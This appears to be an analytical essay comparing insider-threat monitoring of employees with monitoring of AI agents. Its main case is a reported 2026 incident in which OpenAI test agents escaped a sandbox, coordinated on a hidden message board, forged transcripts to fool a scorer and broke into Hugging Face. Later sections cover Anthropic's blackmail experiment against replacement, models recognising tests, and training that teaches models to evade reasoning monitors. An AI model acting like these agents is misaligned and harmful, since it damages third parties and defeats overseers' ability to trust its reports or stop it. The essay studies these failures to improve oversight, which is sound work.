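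However, the incident is weaker evidence for his argument than it looks. A base-rate problem would normally produce too many alerts for anyone to read, but Küsters describes a monitor that raised no alerts that had any effect. That could also happen if the threshold was too high or the monitor was set to detect the wrong thing. The misconduct also wasn't confined to a single rare transcript. Several agents were sharing attack methods on a common message board, and a system that compared runs might have detected the pattern even if no single run stood out. Küsters gives no rates of his own, so readers cannot tell how difficult detection was.

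The usual reply is that models can review the alerts. A person who has dismissed 9,000 false alerts may not read the next one carefully, but a model can start afresh each time and read the last alert as carefully as the first. Software already does some of this work in security operations centres. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for sorting alerts, cites an earlier system, AACT, that learns from analysts' past decisions and closes harmless alerts by itself. AACT reportedly misses few real ones. A system trained this way may also learn the analysts' mistakes, and Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that analysts do make some.

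The reply addresses fatigue better than it addresses base rates. A model reading the same transcripts is the second reviewer from the example above, so its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong about the same cases as the first. Its mistakes may also be more systematic than a person's. A tired analyst might overlook one dangerous alert in a batch of 20 similar ones, whereas a model that misclassifies that kind of alert could dismiss all 20.

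Models would help more if they investigated alerts instead of only rereading them. For each of the 10,090 alerts, a reviewing agent could look up who owns a server, compare the run with others, check the access logs and ask the engineer about the password. No hub has the staff to do that. Analysts find alarms hard to sort largely because they lack context, so automating these checks could plausibly reduce false alerts more than any other use of automation. But the reviewing agent would need access to a lot of sensitive information, so someone would have to monitor it too.

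## What happened when warnings existed but were missed

A good detection rate is of little use if monitoring doesn't cover the place where the misconduct happens, or if the people who receive a correct alert let the activity continue. These two failures need different remedies, since more software may fix gaps in coverage without improving how people respond to alerts. The failures often occur together, but accounts of an incident sometimes mention only one.

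### Two leaks from classified networks

Edward Snowden, a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, copied a very large number of classified documents there before flying to Hong Kong in May 2013. Manning's leak came before Executive Order 13587, but Snowden left about six months after the White House issued the Minimum Standards. In October 2013 Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site because the network there lacked the bandwidth to run it properly.

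The report is probably accurate, though the officials were anonymous. But somebody did question Snowden's activity at least once, according to a February 2014 New York Times article, so the shortened version people sometimes repeat, that nobody was watching him, goes too far. Snowden, a systems administrator, answered that he was doing routine maintenance, which can involve copying many files. The explanation sounded legitimate, and he carried on.

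Officials also told the Times that the monitors at NSA headquarters in Maryland would almost certainly have caught Snowden. Nobody can test that now, and it is easier for an agency to blame a missing upgrade than a question that somebody asked and then dropped. The dates also complicate the officials' account. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden began large-scale copying in the summer of 2012, before the Minimum Standards existed and about two weeks after managers reprimanded him over a workplace dispute.

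Jack Teixeira's case was mainly a failure to respond to warnings. He was an airman who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job gave him access to a top-secret network but no reason to study the intelligence on it. In 2022 and 2023, he shared classified documents in chat groups on Discord.

Jack Teixeira's superiors noticed that he was studying classified intelligence unrelated to his job. In September 2022 someone saw him take notes on it and put a note in his pocket, and he was ordered to stop taking notes. In October he asked suspiciously specific questions at a briefing. His superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, but also offered to let him train for an intelligence job. Early in 2023 a colleague saw him reading unrelated intelligence again, and a supervisor recorded it in a memo. The FBI arrested him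 that April, after the documents had spread across social media.

The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, found that people in Jack Teixeira's unit and chain of command knew of as many as four questionable incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld some details, fearing that security officials might "overreact". The Inspector General thought that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

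Monitoring coverage was also poor, as the Inspector General found that people on the night shift could spend hours alone and that nobody controlled what they printed. But Teixeira's supervisors had already received several warnings, and a printing alert would have given them one more. The alert would have been more useful to analysts at a hub outside the unit, who did not work with him and could have connected the incidents.

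### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Coverage and response both failed when agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some safeguards that its customers' models have. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. They could fetch software only through an internal service called Artifactory.

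About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The discussions had started by accident in May, when an agent in training needed a missing file and left a request for it in Artifactory, in case another agent had a copy. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. The table follows OpenAI's own chronology.

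| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continues into June |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents scanning the research network | Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
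| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic makes Artifactory unavailable, which triggers an alert | Responders find that agents have gained administrator access, take Artifactory offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Cyber testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
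| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | Responders start stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and the two companies match their evidence |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Six days later, an alert led OpenAI to discover that the agents had also attacked its own systems, and it found the Hugging Face break-in while investigating that attack.

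OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents' activity two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly identified the test behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. This may be literally true, because the alerts went to security staff, but it gives the impression that monitoring detected nothing.

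An outage a week before the agents entered Hugging Face revealed that they had taken control of Artifactory, which they had been misusing since the spring. Küsters wrote incorrectly that OpenAI learned of the break-in about two months later from an outage.

### Why the early warnings did not stop the runs

One team at OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI knew. According to OpenAI, even after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The information was inside the company but had not reached the people deciding whether to resume testing.

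OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. One likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about them scanning a network would look like one of the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues describe. Snowden's talk of routine maintenance worked in much the same way. In both cases, the alert or question concerned real misconduct that could be explained as part of the assigned job.

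Staff responded more energetically to the outage, but they treated the problem as a software flaw. They removed a shared password, blocked the routes the agents had used, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later an agent had found another way to the internet.

The repair had not changed the agents. OpenAI says it had trained the research model while the message board and internet access were available, and that some training tasks rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Teixeira's superiors made a similar mistake when they told him to stop taking notes, because they forbade one method but left him with the same access and the same interest in the material.

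An agency would have had only one airman to deal with, but a habit that a model learns in training can appear in every run. A developer that discovers the habit in one place therefore has reason to expect it elsewhere. OpenAI blocked the test completely on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. A similar response on 27 June would probably have prevented the break-in.

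The case also doesn't support limiting access first and addressing the agents' behaviour later. OpenAI did limit access, but the agents found flaws in Artifactory, the service that enforced the limits. Better isolation might have held, since thousands of agents shared that one service.

### What the agents wrote while nobody was reading

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came from tools that watch networks and servers. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' chains of thought, which it says had historically focused on internal coding rather than research work such as training and evaluation. The few alerts OpenAI reported from five months of monitoring therefore came from its coding agents and do not show what was happening in tests like ExploitGym.

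This resembles the gap in Hawaii, where the agency had suitable software but had not yet installed it where it was needed. If anything, OpenAI's gap is harder to justify. The agents in ExploitGym had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's ordinary coding agents and were instructed to attack software, so OpenAI had more reason to monitor their reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what someone reading the agents' transcripts and messages would have found. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with the chains of thought intact, and more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had posted on the main message board. About 700 of those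 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents often wrote that they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Others limited what they did, for example by refusing to email a researcher under false pretences, but METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed much.

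No agent told a human, though METR found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, while others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. Teixeira's colleagues had a reporting channel and chose not to use it fully. A developer could easily give agents a clear channel, but the agents' eagerness to help one another is a reason not to depend on it.

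METR and OpenAI disagree about the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the test answers online. METR found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. In METR's account, they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got the answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers. METR's account is based on more evidence about individual agents, but a language model classified their motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications carefully.

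The agents treated the scorer as a threat and developed ways to falsify transcripts, a more serious problem for anyone who relies on them. They could make the transcript show a different command from the one that had run, or replace a command's output. At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, contained such forgeries. Those METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

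This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two organisations may be counting different attempts or referring to different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, it is safer to assume that a capable agent can sometimes falsify part of its transcript, as an employee with administrator access can sometimes alter a log.

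The chain of thought was more reliable. An agent had to take visible steps to set up a forgery, and METR found no agents trying to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer. A forgery could have fooled a monitor that read only commands and outputs, but a monitor that also read the reasoning would have seen the plan. This supports Korbak and colleagues' case for reading the reasoning, at least for models that write as openly as these did, but it is weak evidence about models that conceal their thoughts.

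METR's investigation also shows how difficult it is to read transcripts at scale. Many ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text), so the investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, do most of the analysis. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a diagnostic test, and the model summarising the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it could not rule out that its AI analysts had deliberately deceived it, although it found no specific instance.

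OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published version. The two organisations agreed on seven questions. Six closely follow questions from an earlier METR post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test contributed to the misconduct. METR took no payment and says it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes, so METR's report cannot be used to confirm OpenAI's claims about them.

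### Whether the present monitoring would have worked

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible because the agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, more than three days later. More than 50 agents were using the main message board within hours of its first message, and many wrote openly about cheating.

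OpenAI's claim is weakened by the fact that it was made after the company had studied the incident. OpenAI says that hindsight helped it improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and a monitor adjusted in light of an attack should be able to find the same attack. The NSA officials' confidence that headquarters would have caught Snowden has a similar weakness, although the NSA's monitors already existed at the time.

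The claim also leaves out how many other alerts the security team would have received. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and cheating on tests is common among current models. If the monitor had sent an alert about every agent that discussed a shortcut, the correct one might have arrived a day early among several hundred others. This is the base-rate problem again, and a single reconstructed success can't show that OpenAI has solved it.

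OpenAI makes a similar claim about a tool that reviews its coding agents' riskier actions before they happen. OpenAI says that in preliminary tests, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined from the incident. These tests have the same limitation, and they don't show how often the tool would interrupt an agent doing legitimate work.

A better test would use records that nobody had consulted while improving the monitor. OpenAI could run the monitor over several months of ordinary research work, publish how many times a week it would have paged someone, and ask outsiders to judge how many of those alerts were correct. It could also report when the monitor would first have paged someone during the training runs in May and June. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their environment more and more during training, so an early alert in those runs would be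 more impressive than one three days before the break-in.

The alert of 27 June did not lead to action, so OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts may matter more than the monitor's improved recall. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

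This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run and did not think they had one. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong, which would have been difficult after they had found agents using an unauthorised message board to move through the network. But if staff may count an alert as false because hacking is normal in a hacking test, they could make the same mistake again within the 30 minutes.

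The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents took control of a machine outside their container and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If staff had met both 30-minute targets, they would have paused the activity by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

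People still have to carry out these goals. OpenAI is building software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It is also writing down which behaviour requires escalation and who has authority to stop a run, neither of which seems to have been clear in June. It plans to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to every workload in which a model can use tools, which would close the gap in coverage if completed.

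If most pages are false alarms, a strict pause rule will also make researchers lose a lot of work and put staff under pressure to call doubtful alerts false. Teixeira's colleagues withheld what they knew partly because they expected security officials to overreact. A developer could reduce the pressure by making pauses easy to reverse and by not blaming the person who orders one. Both are easier when the decision affects a test run rather than an airman's career.

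### From discovery to notice

An affected organisation may not hear about misconduct promptly even after it is found. In another case in 2026, a portal for Medicare (the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65) was accessed in June. The access was discovered only in August, and the government was notified in September. Faster alerts could shorten the delay before discovery, but the delay between discovery and notification depended on people deciding whom to tell and when.

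On the day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, it told Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. It had unusually strong reasons to be quick, because Hugging Face had already announced the incident and could match the stolen credentials. A developer may be slower to disclose an incident that only it knows about.

The law may not fill that gap. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack never reached the market.

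## How people and models behave when they know they are observed

Monitoring can change the behaviour it is meant to record. When a company starts using software to check for theft, an employee who has been stealing may stop (deterrence), keep stealing in a way the software does not detect (concealment), or stop only at the tills he thinks the company checks (good behaviour only while watched).

Deterrence, concealment and good behaviour only while watched all reduce the number of alerts, so a manager cannot tell from the alerts which one has occurred. Concealment hides harm that deterrence would have prevented. Good behaviour only while watched is useful if somebody always watches, but it makes a test a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Telling the three apart requires a measure of misconduct that the people under observation don't know about or can't influence.

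### Theft by restaurant staff

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, had something close to such a measure. They studied 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searches till records for six well-known ways of stealing. In the most common one, a customer pays for a drink, and the waiter moves it to the bill of another table that ordered the same thing and pockets the difference. The vendor also ran the program on older records, so the researchers could see thefts from before the managers had any reports.

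The restaurants received the program at different times, mainly because the vendor's installation team had to travel between them. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare each restaurant that had the program with restaurants still waiting for it, measuring the change at both over the same weeks. Detectable theft fell by 22 per cent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The drop was larger in the third month than in the first, so it was probably not a brief reaction to novelty, although the researchers could not follow every restaurant for that long.

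Dismissals explain little of this. Most managers were reluctant to fire the workers they now knew were stealing, because they would have had to replace much of their staff. Instead, they announced the program or let word of it spread. The researchers followed individual workers over time and found that the same people stole less. Staff with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but seldom within two weeks of a report that named them, which suggests they left by choice.

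Waiters who had heard about the program might have switched to a trick it doesn't recognise, in which case the 22 per cent fall in measured theft would partly reflect concealment. That is less likely because weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 per cent, and it would not have risen if waiters had simply stolen the same money another way. Pierce and colleagues suggest that waiters, who depend on tips, made up for their lost income by selling more, or that the program ended far more theft than it could prove. The rise in revenue is more than a hundred times the measured fall in theft, which is a little suspicious, but the researchers found no comparable effect when they reran the analysis with the installation dates shuffled at random.

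The restaurants left the program running, so the study can't show what the waiters would have done without it. An experiment at a telemarketing company, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, comes closer to testing how people behave without monitoring. Callers earned bonuses for the pledges they collected, minus any the company could not confirm. The company changed the number of bad calls it reported to them so that it seemed to be checking less than it was. Cheating went up, but a substantial number of callers cheated no more than before, so the expectation of being caught had kept only some of the staff honest.

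### When monitoring makes people behave worse

Other research suggests that monitoring can instead increase misconduct. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues describe a survey of more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This might only mean that employers with badly behaved staff buy more monitoring, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, after telling half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. The employees who expected surveillance cheated more.

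The explanation offered by Thiel and colleagues is that people under surveillance feel less responsible for what they do. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker when the experimenters treated people respectfully and paid the reward they had promised. (The academic version of the research is *Stripped of agency* (2023).)

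A field experiment, *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, found no effect of monitoring on theft. About 10 per cent of all participants stole something. Monitoring did make people less punctual, which the researchers interpret as retaliation for being distrusted.

These results can be reconciled with the restaurant findings. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter theft by restaurant workers. They think it works when the employer targets one kind of misconduct and responds to it immediately, but backfires when the employer also has to rely on people's consciences. Participants in an experiment also have little to lose by cheating.

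User activity monitoring has features of both situations. A spy risks prison, and a banner reminds every user of a classified network that the agency is recording. But the agency also records much that has nothing to do with espionage. The monitoring may deter some people from stealing documents while making loyal employees more resentful and more careless about small rules. That resentment would matter, since most of the computer saboteurs in the study that Bunn and Sagan cite acted after a dispute or similar event at work. No agency appears to have published experiments like these on a classified network, so the monitoring's deterrent effect is as uncertain as its detection rate.

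### An insider who knew about the monitoring

Nathan Laatsch, the IT specialist from the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information to a foreign government. Townhall's *Ex-Defense Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called his offence "the very thing he was supposed to prevent". Laatsch had joined the agency in 2019 and must have known better than almost anyone that it monitored its users.

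ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* gives details from the court records. Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it classified material, because he objected to the Trump administration. To prove who he was, he attached photographs of two of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out, and investigators identified him from the details he left visible. An undercover FBI agent then wrote to him, posing as that government's representative. Laatsch copied material onto a notepad at his desk, hid the pages in his socks, and on 1 May 2025 left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Arlington. The FBI arrested him on 29 May.

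Laatsch concealed his activity by copying documents by hand, whatever his reasons for choosing that method, because the software would probably have recorded it if he had emailed the files or copied them electronically. Copying by hand is also very slow. His first delivery contained nine documents, while Manning took hundreds of thousands. If monitoring drove Laatsch to use a notepad, it limited the damage even though it did not deter him, and a count of alerts would not show that benefit.

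It is less clear whether the agency would have caught him on its own. The FBI began its operation after receiving a tip, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. Cameras inside the agency filmed him tearing off pages and putting them in his socks, but the footage ALXnow describes begins on 15 April, weeks after the tip, when investigators already knew whom to watch. His case also can't show how often monitoring deters people, because employees who consider selling secrets and decide against it don't end up in court.

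### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Researchers can put a language model in the same tempting situation hundreds of times and see what changes the outcome. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment of this kind and compared the behaviour it found to an insider threat.

Each model played "Alex", a fictional company's agent, which could read all the company's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was moving away from that goal, and that an executive called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and was about to replace Alex with a system that shared the company's new aims. The emails implied that Alex had no other way to prevent this, because colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and the chief executive and the board could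 not be reached.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, with 100 runs each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the standard prompt. In a control version with no replacement and no conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed him.

These rates don't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more. Anthropic also concedes that presenting the affair and the replacement together may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use the affair to stop the replacement.

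In a further experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real in 21.4 per cent and that it was an evaluation in 64.8 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real (59 of 107) and 6.5 per cent of those it called an evaluation (21 of 324).

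The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. The model produced that belief itself, rather than being assigned it by the researchers, and did so in the same reasoning that led to its decision. Something earlier in that reasoning may have affected both. Anthropic adds that what a model writes about its situation may not match what determined its behaviour, and says it cannot be sure of any of its conclusions on this point.

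Asking the question also seems to have reduced blackmail. The rate over the 500 runs was between 16 and 30 per cent, depending on how often the model resorted to blackmail in the 69 runs where it gave no verdict. Without the question, Opus 4's rate was 96 per cent in the main version and 86 per cent when it faced replacement but had no conflicting goal. A short notice that the scenario might be a test therefore coincided with a much larger drop than most employers could expect from a warning banner.

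But an employee who reads a banner learns that the documents are real and that somebody may be checking, whereas Anthropic's notice raised the possibility that Johnson did not exist. A model that behaves well after reading the notice may be responding to the prospect of observation, or it may have recognised an exercise and given the answer that seemed to be expected. An agency would want to know which, because only the response to observation would carry over to real work under a monitor.

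### Recognising tests in 2026

More recent models also recognise many tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. It found signs that the model knew it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast, a news site. This figure is not comparable with the 64.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4 if Apollo did not ask Astra whether it was being tested, as Anthropic had asked Opus. If Apollo judged by what the model wrote, the true share could be higher, since a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

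In its system card for Astra, the document reporting its tests of the model, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show about behaviour outside tests. One of its most favourable results is an example. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, did so 48 per cent of the time, while OpenAI reports that Astra never did.

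This could be a real improvement, since OpenAI had strong reasons to train the behaviour out and knew exactly what it was looking for. But a test modelled on a famous incident may be easy for a newer model to recognise. To tell the difference, OpenAI could report how often Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test, and whether the result held in the runs where it didn't. This would still miss cases where the model recognised the test but didn't write that down.

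The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result. Forkast reports that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in the institute's simulated environments, including writing malicious code, inventing identities and planting malware in software repositories. The Next Web reported that it did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that nobody had requested the attacks and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Evaluation awareness complicates this finding too. A model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely because no real company will suffer, which would make it look worse than it is.

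One way to avoid this problem is to examine the model's real work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's external use that involves tools, and that this takes significant computing power. Those records could show whether the 0 per cent figure holds outside the laboratory, except for any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

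### Insider-risk measures tried on models

Government insider-threat programs monitor staff, but they also remind them of the rules and give them somewhere to take a grievance or concern. Wiser Human, a small AI safety organisation, tested similar measures on Anthropic's blackmail scenario, including compliance bulletins and channels through which the agent could escalate a problem. It drew on situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to reduce crime by changing the circumstances that make it attractive rather than by reforming the offender.

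The most effective measure cut the average rate of blackmail across ten models from 38.7 per cent to 0.85 per cent without any retraining. The main findings held for all ten, which makes it less likely that they depend on some peculiarity of Claude's training.

The table sets this beside the two changes that Anthropic tried on the same scenario.

| Change to the scenario | Models | Blackmail before | Blackmail after |
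|---|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, with two other rules | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 37% |
| A notice that this is either a test or real, and a request to decide which | Claude Opus 4 | 86–96% | 16–30% |
| Wiser Human's most effective measure | Average of ten models | 38.7% | 0.85% |

The last row has at least three possible explanations. The bulletin may have worked because it stated the rules. The escalation channel may have worked because it gave the models a way to pursue their aim without blackmail. Or the models may have taken both as signs that somebody at the company was paying attention, and responded to the risk of detection.

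Telling a model the rules is probably not enough. Opus 4 had an explicit prohibition in Anthropic's version and still resorted to blackmail in more than a third of runs. The escalation channel seems the most likely cause of most of the drop in blackmail, because Anthropic had designed the scenario so that every honest route looked hopeless, and a channel gives the model an honest route that might work. Fear of detection is harder to rule out, since an address for reporting problems implies that someone reads the reports. The models and the wording also differ between the two sets of experiments, so the table is only weak evidence about the cause.

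An experiment could separate the explanations by testing every combination of the bulletin, the channel and an explicit warning of monitoring, which makes eight versions of the scenario. The researchers would also need to count how often the models wrote that they were in a test. It is not very realistic for a company to send its software agent a compliance bulletin just before an executive's affair comes to light, and some of the improvement might come from models noticing this.

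A measure that works through fear of detection should stop working when the agent has reason to think nobody is watching, but an agent with a useful channel for reporting has less need to misbehave. Wiser Human presents its measures as a way to reduce how often a monitor has to catch misbehavior. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would be a harder case, because some of them decided that reporting was not their task, and a channel would not have helped with those.

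### What happens when training penalises bad reasoning

In its 2025 experiment on agents that cheated on software tests, OpenAI also tried giving an agent a lower reward in training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This agent cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than an agent trained without the penalty. But the monitor missed almost all of its remaining cheating, so anyone judging by the number of alerts would have thought the training had almost eliminated cheating. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

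The monitor in that experiment could read only the agent's reasoning. A monitor that also saw the agent's code changes would probably have caught some of the cheating. The result is therefore strong evidence that training can make reasoning less informative, but weaker evidence that a company that reads the whole transcript would miss the misconduct.

Agencies keep their triggers secret, and a person who knew a trigger could avoid it. A developer that trains a model against its own monitor in effect reveals the triggers to the model. The model never sees the monitor's instructions, but over many thousands of attempts, training favours whatever the monitor does not flag.

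OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning in this way, but in 2026 a new automated check showed that the company had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for models it had since released. OpenAI listed the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the small versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

After accidentally grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI showed an early draft of its report to Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* praises OpenAI for disclosing the mistake and for changing the text to address the most important criticisms.

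The damage was plausibly small, because an occasional, unintended reward for some feature of the reasoning is a much weaker pressure than a penalty aimed at every incriminating thought. It seems more worrying that OpenAI's policy failed across several models before anyone noticed. A customer who used a monitor on one of those models had no way of knowing that the conditions the monitor depended on might have changed. An agency that buys models would have reason to ask each developer whether it has a policy and how it checks that the policy is followed.

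### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went further in its September 2026 statement about Astra, this time reporting a measured decline. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. A monitor with the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths.

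OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade them. It saw no sign of the model hiding a line of reasoning inside ordinary text. This suggested to OpenAI that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

That limit is roughly what one would expect from Korbak and colleagues' working-memory argument. The limit is only partly reassuring, because an agent with wide access may need few steps to do serious harm.

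The cause of the decline is less certain. Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers more than once. In principle, this lets a model think more before writing anything, which raises the limit on unwritten thinking that the working-memory argument depends on. But Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried mainly that OpenAI's example would make the technique normal and lead other companies to adopt it, and less that looping had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Forkast reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that scaling up such hidden computation could destroy chain-of-thought monitoring altogether. It also names Tomek Korbak, the lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, as one of two researchers who publicly expressed deep concern about the decline.

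Forkast reports that monitors that saw only an agent's actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. If this holds up, a developer could rely more on tool calls and less on reasoning. Monitoring agents would then be more like monitoring employees, and the developer would lose some of its main advantage over a government hub, which is the chance to read why an agent did something.

OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This may well be true, and a better-behaved model that is somewhat harder to monitor could be safer than a worse one whose intentions are plain in its reasoning. But most of the evidence for the better behaviour comes from tests, and Astra appears to recognise many of them as tests. The usual way to check whether a model behaved well for the right reasons is to read its reasoning, which has become weaker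 evidence.

### Whether people and models evade monitoring in the same sense

Apollo Research argues that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Both have privileged access and can act against the wishes of the organisation that granted it. The claim is reasonable for damage, since a leaked document does the same harm whoever leaked it. It applies less well to evasion, because an organisation's best response depends on how the evasion came about.

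When we say that a person evades monitoring, we normally mean that he knows about it, wants to avoid it and changes his behaviour for that reason. The agent that OpenAI penalised in training changed its behaviour, but it need not have known that a monitor existed. Training made some kinds of reasoning less common because the monitor flagged them, much as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it does not kill. "Hidden intent" is a convenient name for the result, but it may suggest more planning than took place.

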